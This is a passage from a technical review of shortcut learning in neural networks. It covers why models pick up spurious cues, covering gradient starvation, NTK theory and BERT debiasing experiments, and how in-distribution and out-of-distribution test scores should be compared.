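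Gradient starvation by the cue doesn't fully explain this result. By the formula above, a cue that is right 95% of the time leaves a gradient of 0.095, about a fifth of the initial value. The networks also fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples, so they had probably memorised most of those that the simple feature couldn't classify correctly. Once a network has memorised an example, that example's gradient is small too, so it does little to help the network learn the complex features.

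Real data rarely divide into such clear features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper provides one and establishes simplicity bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

### A test with coloured digits

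Pezeshki and colleagues tested gradient starvation on handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% of one part of the training data, 90% of the other part, and only 10% of the test data. A model trained the ordinary way reached 23.7% accuracy on this test, while one trained on grey versions of the images reached 73.0%.

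Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. This prevents the cue from producing very large margins, so the examples that the model can classify using the cue keep more of their gradient. The method brought accuracy to 68.4% without removing the colour.

However, a quarter of the digits had wrong labels, so shape could match the recorded label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label better in both parts of the training data, so even the best possible model for those data would follow colour when the two disagreed. The failure of ordinary training is therefore not clear evidence of gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method on the shifted test data, as is usual for this task, so 68.4% is what spectral decoupling can achieve with that tuning, not what researchers could expect without such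 data.

### Theories of why the cue comes first

Complexity isn't the only reason a network may learn a cue early. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a cue can come first because so many examples share it. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, and the output splits into components called *eigenfunctions*. With squared-error loss, the share of the original error that remains in component i after time t is

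$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t},$$

where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the component's eigenvalue. Suppose the cue's component has an eigenvalue of 9 and the intended feature's has an eigenvalue of 1. When only 1% of the error remains in the cue's component, 60% remains in the other.

Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network trained on clustered data and show that directions associated with large clusters have large eigenvalues. If most examples are cue-aligned, the largest clusters share the cue, so the network learns it first. In small image networks, the components with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to planted patches or to backgrounds.

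A model can learn the easy cue before the intended feature without gradient starvation. With squared-error loss, each component follows its own schedule, so learning the cue quickly doesn't delay the intended feature. With logistic loss, the components share a gradient that shrinks as any of them reduces the loss, so learning the cue can slow learning of the intended feature. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that most earlier theory covered squared error, although classifiers are usually trained with logistic loss.

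Even with squared error, the cue can keep more influence after training ends. If the cluster centres μ_k are at right angles to one another, cluster k contains a share π_k of the data, and v is the average variance within clusters, the final weight of the corresponding component has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{v+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose two cue-aligned clusters each contain 45% of the data, two clusters of counterexamples each contain 5%, and all the centres have length 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones. With a variance of 0.001, they are almost equal. Deleting examples until the clusters are the same size would equalise the weights in either case, but would change them little at the lower variance.

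Lim and colleagues also show that a cue can dominate even under spectral decoupling, so its influence doesn't come only from large margins. They report that the general pattern extends to ResNet-18, where cues were less predictive than the intended features but aligned better with the leading eigenfunctions.

The feature a network learns first need not dominate at the end of training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports another experiment with coloured digits, in which the network learned colour rapidly and digit shape became dominant only later. The paper's theory predicts that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the cue, while using small random batches favours the intended feature. In the paper's experiments, smaller batches did reduce reliance on the cue, and adding noise to the images increased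 it. The theory assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for colour and shape, and does not explain how they form.

### When BERT picks up a cue

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tracked BERT as it trained on data with a planted cue. They added a number that stood for one of the labels to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses, and it matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Within 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy approached 100% on a test set where the number was always right and 0% on one where it was always wrong. The pattern was clearest when the number was most reliable in training.

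Their self-debiasing method is based on this early stage and uses a briefly trained copy of BERT as the bias-only model. With reweighting, the method raised the main model's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%, compared with 69.2% when the weights came from a bias-only model built for word overlap.

The briefly trained model learns more than cues, though. Utama and colleagues trained ten copies of BERT this way and divided the MNLI development set by whether a simple word-overlap model could solve each pair. One copy failed to train and only guessed. The other nine scored 79–85% on the pairs the word-overlap model could solve and 56–59% on the rest. When the set was divided using a hypothesis-only model instead, they scored 72–77% and 48–50%. Even the lower scores are well above the one third expected by chance, so these copies had either partly learned the intended feature or found other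 cues. Deleting every example that the briefly trained model solves would therefore remove some that are easy for legitimate reasons.

BERT can also pick up a cue later in training. In one version of their method, Utama and colleagues gradually restored the weight of the discounted examples during training. The more fully they restored it by the end, the worse the model performed on PAWS, until it was no better than an ordinary model. They conclude that BERT can learn cues even at the end of training. But this experiment doesn't isolate the end, because the weights had been rising all along. On a task with two labels, an example to which the bias-only model gives a probability of 0.95 starts with a weight of 0.05. In the run that restored the weights most fully, this weight has already reached 0.19 halfway through training.

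He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, tested timing more directly by changing the loss for only part of training. Their method, SoftLE, first trains an ordinary model. If that model is more than 90% confident about an example, SoftLE moves part of the target probability from the true label to an extra dummy label. A second model then trains on the new targets, and the dummy label is not used at test time. They trained BERT for five epochs on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and tested it on two challenge sets designed to reduce cues in the claims.

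| Training | FEVER (%) | First challenge set (%) | Second challenge set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels throughout | 85.6 | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| Soft labels throughout | 86.6 | 57.7 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary labels in the first two epochs only | 87.5 | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary labels in the last two epochs only | 87.1 | 57.8 | 64.4 |

The version trained with ordinary labels in the first epochs had the highest score on all three tests. If those epochs decided whether BERT would rely on cues, ordinary labels should have done the most harm there. He, Deng and colleagues suggest that BERT benefits from superficial features at first and that the soft labels then stop it from relying on them alone. The published scores don't include the variation between training runs, so the differences of two or three points on the challenge sets may be partly due to chance. Still, the scores don't support the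 idea that debiasing has to begin at the start of training.

Deletion can also shorten training. If researchers delete two thirds of the examples and keep the number of epochs and the batch size the same, the model gets a third as many updates. Tu and colleagues found that BERT learns from counterexamples late in training, so a shorter run could end before the model has learned the intended feature. Training on a random subset of the same size helps control for this, but only if both runs are long enough.

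### Varying the share of easy questions

The most controlled evidence on the balance between easy and hard examples comes from reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of each question, one solvable by a shortcut and one that required recognising a paraphrase. In one of their two datasets, the shortcut was to pick the only phrase of the right type. For "When did Luther graduate?", the easier passage contained only one year, 1506. The harder passage also contained 1501, so the model had to connect graduating with receiving a master's degree.

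BERT and an older model, BiDAF, were trained on sets in which the easier versions made up between 0% and 90% of the questions. The sets had the same number of questions and mostly the same topics and vocabulary. On this dataset, BiDAF's F1 score on the harder questions fell from 69% when the training set had no easier questions to 55% when 90% were easier. Its score on the easier questions changed little. BERT scored higher overall but also did worse on the harder questions as the share of easier ones rose.

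Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of easy questions hinders models from learning to recognise paraphrases. But replacing hard questions with easy ones also leaves fewer hard ones to learn from. When 90% of the 6,306 training questions in this dataset were easy, only about 630 required paraphrasing. Training a model on those 630 alone would show whether the easy questions did harm, in which case it would score above the roughly 55% reached with them included, or merely failed to help, in which case it would score about the same.

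The training curves support the order of learning that gradient starvation predicts. When 90% of the questions were easy, BiDAF's score on the easy test questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps and then stayed near 85%, while its score on the harder ones barely changed for the next 800 steps. When only 10% were easy, the gap between the two scores first widened to 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the score on the harder questions passed 60%. The gap is an imperfect measure of reliance on the shortcut, because the easy passages contain fewer wrong answers and would be easier for any model.

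Lai and colleagues also measured how hard each version was to learn on its own. BERT needed 250 steps to reach an F1 score of 90% on the easy training questions and 350 on the hard ones. When they blocked some of the units in BERT's last hidden layer, it needed 96 units to score 91% on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones. The modest difference in training time suggests that paraphrasing wasn't very hard for BERT to learn when nothing easier was available.

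### Choosing which easy examples to delete

If the cue blocks the intended feature by making the loss small, some cue-aligned examples may do more harm than others. An example can teach both the cue and the intended feature if the feature is clear, but it can teach little except the cue if the feature is obscure. Mulchandani and Kim studied this in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (2025). They found that even a small number of examples with a simple cue and a complex intended feature can make a model rely mainly on the cue, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026).

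An ordinary difficulty score can't identify those examples. Fazla and Hashemi prove this for the early training of a simplified network with two labels. If α is the share of cue-aligned examples, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the intended feature, the cue dominates at first whenever

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

When the cue is sufficiently stronger than the intended feature, every cue-aligned example soon has an expected loss below log 2, the loss of a model that gives each label a probability of one half, and every counterexample has an expected loss above it. If 95% of the examples are cue-aligned, the cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature for this to happen. If 75% are, it has to be twice as strong. The loss then mostly reflects whether the cue was right and is a poor measure of how hard the intended feature was to recognise.

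Fazla and Hashemi's method gives each example two scores from two models:

1. Train a biased model. After each epoch, increase the weight of the examples with the lowest loss, so that it concentrates on whatever it finds easy.
2. Freeze that model and train a second one together with it, using the same combination of predictions as product of experts.
3. Average each model's loss on each example over the epochs. The first average estimates how hard the cue is to use, and the second how hard the intended feature is.
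4. Keep the examples on which the biased model does badly, which are probably counterexamples.
5. Fill the remaining places with cue-aligned examples. For a large subset, choose those with the easiest intended features. For a small one, sample evenly across the range of difficulty to preserve variety.

They tested this on four image datasets, including a set of coloured digits, Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars. The table shows worst-group accuracy after ordinary training with balanced classes, averaged over three runs. Each subset contains a tenth of the training data.

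| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random subset | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Hardest examples by a single score | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Random subset with groups balanced | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Subset chosen with two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The two scores clearly select better examples than chance, and Fazla and Hashemi don't need to know which examples contain the cue. But on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, random selection with balanced groups does just as well, so the difficulty of the intended feature seems to add nothing there. About 5% of the Waterbirds images are counterexamples. If the method found them all, they would make up half of the subset, and the background would no longer predict the type of bird.

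On the coloured digits, the two scores beat balanced selection by almost 12 points, but balanced selection varied by about 14 points between runs. The nine-point advantage on MetaShift is more convincing, since both results varied by less than three points. Even so, it may not confirm Mulchandani and Kim's finding, because if a tenth of the data counts as a small subset, the method sampled cue-aligned examples across the whole range of difficulty and didn't specifically exclude those with hard intended features.

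The coloured digits also show that a subset doesn't have to be balanced to help. The colour matched the label in 99.5% of the original examples, so counterexamples could make up at most 5% of the subset. Under the two-label formula, raising their share from 0.5% to 5% increases the gradient towards the intended feature from about 0.01 to 0.095.

The birds in Waterbirds were pasted onto their backgrounds, so Fazla and Hashemi could check the scores against models trained on the birds alone. For the 100 images with the highest scores for the intended feature, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918. A rank correlation would be a stricter test, because losses are never negative and even unrelated sets of losses can have a high cosine similarity.

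### Not learned, or learned but not used

When a network fails on counterexamples, it may never have learned the intended feature, or it may have learned the feature but the cue overrides it. The strict form of starvation predicts that the network never learned the feature. If the network did learn it, a small adjustment may be enough to correct the failures.

Last-layer retraining, called DFR in earlier sections, can help distinguish the two. If retraining only the final layer on balanced data sharply raises accuracy on counterexamples, the frozen layers already contained information about the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed the method in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

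Chaudhuri and colleagues got large gains from last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA, which suggests that their networks already represented birds and hair colour well enough but gave them too little weight. These features may have come from pretraining, however, rather than from the biased data.

The gains aren't always so large. In Fazla and Hashemi's comparison, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.5% on UrbanCars-B and from 73.2% to 75.2% on MetaShift. Training the whole network on their chosen subset reached 84.3% and 79.4%. The frozen layers may therefore have lacked part of the intended feature, although the two methods also used different data. *UNMASK* found no gain in robustness for BERT on MNLI.

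Most deletion experiments compare only the final predictions of a model trained with the cue and a separate model trained without it. They can show that a model could have learned the intended feature without the cue, but they often can't show what the model trained with the cue had learned.

| Experiment | Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues remove the simple feature | Networks that had ignored the complex features now reach 100% | Learnable but not used. For a similar task, they prove that a network with one hidden layer hardly learns the complex feature at all |
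| He, Zha and Wang delete planted label words from SNLI | Accuracy recovers. With the words right 90% of the time, it had fallen by only about 20 points | Learned and still partly used, since a model that only followed the words would have been guessing |
| Lai and colleagues replace 90% of the hard questions with easy ones | BiDAF's F1 score on hard questions is 55% instead of 69% | Partly learned |
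| Reif and Schwartz delete MNLI counterexamples | RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs falls from 56.5% to 2.9% | Either. Retraining the last layer on a few counterexamples would help to decide |
| Ravichander and colleagues remove all planted cues but one, then debias against it | BERT stays at chance on factorisation | Not learned, and the cue wasn't the main obstacle |

Ravichander and colleagues' task with "and" and "or" is the clearest case of a model learning a feature but not using it. BERT solved nearly every pair without the cue but followed the cue when it was present, so starvation can't have prevented BERT from learning the logic. A cue that produces larger scores than the intended feature is enough to explain the result.

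To find out whether a debiased model still represents the cue, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to recover the cue from the model's internal representation. Mendelson and Belinkov reported in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) that debiasing could make the cue easier to recover. This may be because a model needs to detect a cue to correct for it. A successful probe does not prove that the model's predictions depend on the cue.

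Pezeshki and colleagues tested predictions with the digits removed and only the colours left, which again pointed to the wrong label about 90% of the time. Ordinary training and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both networks had learned the colour cue and used it when no other cue was available. The ordinary network was completely confident in these predictions, while the network trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident. With the digits restored, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the spectral decoupling network scored 67.2%. Spectral decoupling had left the colour cue in place, but weak enough for shape to outweigh it.

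## How should in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores be compared?

In Pezeshki and colleagues' last experiment, two networks scored the same on images that contained only colour, but their scores differed by 43 points when the images also contained the digits. A debiasing method can look useless or excellent depending on the test. Most of the evidence on how to compare tests comes from BERT and image classifiers such as ResNet and DenseNet, though a few results from 2025 cover larger models.

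### What each kind of test measures

| Test | How the cue relates to the label | What a high score shows | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | As in training | The model works on familiar data | Whether it used the cue |
| Counterexamples only | Always wrong | The model doesn't follow the cue | Whether it has learned the cue in reverse |
| Cue-balanced | Present but uninformative | The model works even when the cue could mislead it | Which group its errors fall in |
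| Cue-free | Absent | The model has learned something besides the cue | Whether the cue overrides it when present |
| Different dataset for the same task | Usually unknown | The model works on data from another source | Why the score changed |

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* reports the last three side by side, along with a reference model trained on clean images. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and malignant lesions in skin images from the ISIC dataset. They modified the training images to include a cue that always matched the label, such as faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a random position. The "student" is their debiased model, which trained on these images with guidance from a teacher trained only on clean ones.

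The scores are AUC values. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test and training | X-rays, noise | X-rays, square | Skin, noise | Skin, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cue-balanced** | | | | |
| Clean-trained reference | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.749 | 0.808 |
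| Ordinary training | 0.489 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.612 |
| Student | 0.689 | 0.761 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| **Cue-free** | | | | |
| Clean-trained reference | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Ordinary training | 0.491 | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.745 |
| Student | 0.741 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| **Different dataset** | | | | |
| Clean-trained reference | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Ordinary training | 0.461 | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
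| Student | 0.733 | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

Models given ordinary training did badly on both cue-balanced X-ray tests, but the cue-free test shows that the two failures had different causes. The model trained with noise performed at chance when the noise was removed, so it had learned almost nothing about the disease. The model trained with squares reached 0.704, close to the reference's 0.754, so it had learned most of the signs of disease but didn't use them when squares were present.

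A short calculation shows how completely the square took over. Suppose a model scores every image with the cue above every image without it, and uses the signs of disease only to rank images within those two groups, with an AUC of a. If half the images in each class have the cue, then a quarter of all positive-negative pairs have it only in the positive image, and the model always ranks these correctly. Another quarter have it only in the negative image, and the model always gets these wrong. In the remaining half, it is right with probability a:

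$$\text{AUC}_{\text{balanced}}=\tfrac14+\tfrac{a}{2}.$$

With the cue-free scores as a, this predicts 0.60 for X-rays with squares and 0.62 for skin images with squares. The actual scores were 0.55 and 0.61, so both models behaved much like models that rely only on the cue.

A cue can also make the images harder to read. The reference model never trained on noise, yet noise lowered its AUC from 0.754 to 0.709 on X-rays and from 0.811 to 0.749 on skin images. The researchers suspect that noise destroys useful texture. Comparing a debiased model with the reference on the same test is therefore safer than comparing the debiased model's scores across tests.

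The same applies to the gap in detection rates between cue-aligned positive cases and counterexamples. On noisy skin images, the reference had a gap of 41 points, while a model trained in the ordinary way with a weaker noise cue (75% prevalence) had a gap of 25. The smaller gap doesn't mean the second model is less biased, because it was trained on some noisy images and the reference was not.

The different dataset gave the most misleading result. On skin images from another collection, the model trained with noise scored 0.645, almost as high as the reference's 0.677. The same model performed at chance level on clean images from its own dataset, so the other collection alone would have made the noise look nearly harmless. The test also used only 138 images from that collection, so each score has a standard error of about 0.05.

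None of the X-ray or skin tests keeps the cue as it was in training, so they can't show how much accuracy the student gave up on familiar data. (An experiment with synthetic brain scans does keep the cue at its training rate. There the student's gap in detection rates was smaller than with ordinary training but still larger than the reference's.)

### Splitting an ID score into its parts

If every example is either cue-aligned or a counterexample, and the cue is right in a share r of them, then

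$$\text{ID accuracy}=r\,A+(1-r)\,C,$$

where A is the accuracy on cue-aligned examples and C the accuracy on counterexamples. A cue-balanced test gives the two equal weight, so its score is (A + C)/2. If some examples don't contain the cue, they add a third term with its own share and accuracy.

Suppose the cue is right 90% of the time. The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Cue-aligned (%) | Counterexamples (%) | ID (%) | Balanced (%) |
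|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 98 | 40 | 92.2 | 69.0 |
| Mostly ignores the cue | 90 | 80 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| Has learned the cue in reverse | 10 | 95 | 18.5 | 52.5 |

The second model is better for almost any purpose outside the training distribution, but its ID score is lower than the first model's. Its 40-point gain on counterexamples raises the ID score by only 4 points, while its 8-point loss on cue-aligned examples lowers it by 7.2. At r = 0.9, a model must gain nine points on counterexamples to offset a one-point loss on cue-aligned examples.

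A model can therefore lose some ID accuracy because it has dropped a cue that helps on familiar data. How large a loss to expect depends on how many examples the intended feature leaves undecided. Suppose the feature determines the label for 80% of the examples in a two-label task and gives no information about the rest. A model that uses only this feature has to guess on the other 20% and gets about half of them right, for an accuracy of 90%. If it also used a cue that is right 90% of the time, independently of everything else, it could reach 98%. An ID loss of 8 points would then be no reason to worry.

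Ignoring the cue can reduce in-distribution accuracy even more. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a two-label version of the coloured-digit task in which shape alone gives the right answer about 85% of the time. When colour matched the label in 98% of the training data, ordinary training approached 99% accuracy on that distribution, against 85% for a model that used only shape. On test data where colour was wrong 98% of the time, ordinary training got 14% and the shape model still got about 85%. If the ordinary model was right on every test example where colour matched the label, it was right on only about 12% of the others.

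If a model loses more ID accuracy than the cue could have contributed, it has lost something else as well. In Idrissi and colleagues' MNLI data, negation occurs in about 7% of the pairs, and 76% of those are contradictions. If a model went from always following this cue to guessing among three labels on those pairs, it would lose about 3 points of ID accuracy. With He and colleagues' blunt deletion, BERT lost between 19 and 33 points on MNLI. Their bias-only models covered more cues than negation, but product of experts used the same models and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

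The best way to find how far a debiased model's in-distribution score should drop is to run the clean-trained reference on the same test. If the debiased model loses about as much as the reference does, the loss probably comes from giving up the cue. If it loses much more, debiasing has done other damage.

The third model in the table has learned the cue in reverse, which can happen when researchers delete all the cue-aligned examples from the training data. It has the best counterexample score of the three, so researchers should always report that score alongside the score for cue-aligned examples. Its balanced score of 52.5% is close to chance if there are two labels, which is a sign of a problem but not enough to identify the cause. Researchers should also report scores for each label, because a model can improve on one half of HANS just by giving that half's label more often.

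Papers often publish an ID score and a balanced score but not the two group scores. If the tests are otherwise alike, the difference between the groups follows from

$$A-C=\frac{\text{ID}-\text{balanced}}{r-\tfrac12}.$$

This is 23.2 / 0.4 = 58 points for the first model, 10 for the second, and −85 for the third. The negative sign indicates the reversed cue.

OOD scores should also be compared with a ceiling, such as the score of a model that never sees the easy cue. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on coloured digits next to those of a model that sees only grey images. With ordinary training, the score on the shifted test rose from 69% with 500 training examples to 90% with 2,000. About half of this 21-point gain came from learning digits better rather than from robustness, because the grey model also improved, from 82% to 93%. The other half came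 from narrowing the gap to the grey model from 13 points to 3.

### Accuracy on the line

The decomposition compares a few models on one cue. Other studies plot the ID and OOD scores of hundreds of models to look for a pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and found that the ID score often predicted the OOD score almost perfectly.

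The pattern is a straight line after a *probit* transformation, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has this share of the area to its left. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+b.$$

On a remake of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the line explained 99.7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.997). R² was 0.996 for a remake of ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite photos from later years. For animal photos from new camera locations, R² was 0.881 among pretrained models but only 0.536 among those trained from scratch.

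For anyone comparing models, the line is a baseline. A model with a higher OOD score may simply be a better model that lies further up the same line. *Effective robustness*, a measure from earlier work by Taori and colleagues, subtracts the OOD accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}-\Phi\bigl(m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+b\bigr).$$

Suppose m = 0.7 and b = 0. A model with 90% ID accuracy should then get 81.5% on the OOD test, and one with 95% should get 87.5%. If the first model actually gets 85% and the second gets 87%, the second has the higher OOD score, but only the first has positive effective robustness, at 3.5 points.

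Miller and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of its size. These models had lower scores but stayed on the line. This makes the measure useful for deletion experiments, because if deleting chosen examples moves a model off the line, the smaller training set is probably not the reason. The random-subset control is still needed, since nobody has shown that models trained on random subsets also stay on the line for HANS or Waterbirds.

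However, effective robustness does not correct for reversed cues. The same line predicts an OOD score of about 26.5% for the invented model, which has an ID score of 18.5%. If the OOD test consists of counterexamples, the model scores 95%, so its effective robustness is more than 68 points.

Under some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy have no clear linear relationship. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The linear relationship was also weak when ordinary random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

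Miller and colleagues derive a line in a simple model where the two classes are normally distributed clouds of points and the shift moves their centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to whatever direction a classifier uses, so the shift affects all classifiers alike. They note that the line can fail to hold if somebody chooses the direction with knowledge of the classifiers. A challenge set is rather like this case, because its makers pick a cue they expect models to use.

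### When better ID scores go with worse OOD scores

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten DenseNet networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs, with ten random seeds. Within almost every network, more epochs raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The trade-off became much clearer when they added classifiers trained with the gradient penalty from the collage experiments, which makes classifiers rely on different features from one another.

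Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, the pattern disappeared. The models instead formed a vertical line, with similar ID scores but very different OOD scores. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They also cite published results on three language-inference benchmarks in which methods with higher ID scores had lower OOD scores.

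The decomposition shows when to expect each pattern. Let r′ be the share of OOD examples in which the cue is right. The invented model that follows the cue beats the one that mostly ignores it by 8 points on cue-aligned examples and loses by 40 on counterexamples. Its lead on the OOD test is therefore

$$8r'-40(1-r')=48r'-40,$$

which is positive whenever r′ is above 83%. On an "OOD" test where the cue is still right 85% of the time, the cue-follower wins, just as it does on the ID test. With r′ at 50%, it loses by 16 points. A set of models that differ mainly in how much they follow the cue would thus form a rising line on the first test and a falling one on the second. Models that differ mainly in general skill would form a rising line on both.

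Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument against many popular benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Ordinary training often gets the best OOD score on these benchmarks, which is odd if they measure the harm done by shortcut cues. Salaudeen and colleagues set out conditions under which a shift can reliably test reliance on a cue. They show that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation when those conditions hold, but the two are strongly positively correlated on most leading benchmarks. According to an earlier paper on the same problem, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable test has to reverse the cue or weaken it enough.

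This seems to conflict with effective robustness, which needs a line to measure from. The conflict depends partly on which models are plotted. If they all follow the cue to the same degree and differ only in skill, their scores form a rising line even on a cue-balanced test, and a debiased model would score above it. So a strong line is a good reason to doubt a benchmark, but a stronger one if the plot includes models known to ignore the cue. The lack of a line doesn't prove that a test is good either, as the random-noise example shows.

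Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise a related doubt about question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* They compare OOD scores with specific failures already documented in the same kind of model, instead of assuming that a different dataset will expose those failures.

### Averages that hide failures

Averaging over several OOD tests can hide a poor score on the most important one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) discusses the coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues also used. The standard methods did well on the two sets of images where colour usually matches the label and badly on the one where it doesn't, so averaging makes them look mediocre on all three.

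The same can happen inside a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such cases:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and record each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across models.
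4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset would take too long, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The table shows the largest subset of each dataset whose correlation is below −0.3.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
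| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Terra Incognita (camera-trap photos) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

On the full set of X-rays, the correlation was 0.86, so better models seemed to score higher on the benchmark. On the subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs, and on those whose X-rays showed a widened area around the heart. These X-rays come from MIMIC, which the medical-imaging study used as its different dataset, so a good average score on it doesn't rule out failures on particular patients.

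Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect isn't just selecting hard examples. Mislabeling is harder to rule out as an explanation. On a mislabeled example, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, which would also produce a negative correlation. Wrong labels can hardly account for 77% of the X-rays, but they might matter in a subset as small as the one in PACS.

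A correlation also doesn't show by how many points accuracy changes. The subset is more than three times as large as the remaining set of 16,433 X-rays, yet the overall trend is strongly positive. As ID accuracy rises, accuracy on the remaining X-rays must therefore rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the subset. The decline on the subset could be real but fairly gradual.

### What recent debiasing papers report

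Two papers test new debiasing methods on BERT with the usual pairs of ID and challenge sets. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) introduces InterpoLL, which mixes a little of the internal representation of a probable counterexample into that of a cue-aligned example with the same label. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) hides the words that a trained model relies on most and penalises the new model if this changes its predictions. The table shows the change in score from ordinary training, in points.

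| Method | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | Quora (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Korakakis and colleagues** | | | | |
| Product of experts | −1.1 | +7.3 | −1.1 | +17.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +9.5 | −0.4 | +18.9 |
| Group DRO | −0.6 | +10.1 | −0.7 | +19.1 |
| InterpoLL | −0.3 | +13.2 | −0.4 | +23.1 |
| **Li, Tang and colleagues** | | | | |
| Reweighting | −3.1 | +6.2 | −5.8 | +23.9 |
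| Confidence regularisation | −0.6 | +5.3 | −2.0 | +9.5 |
| Learned mixin | −0.2 | +1.6 | −4.4 | +23.3 |
| DBR | 0.0 | +6.2 | −0.3 | +8.3 |

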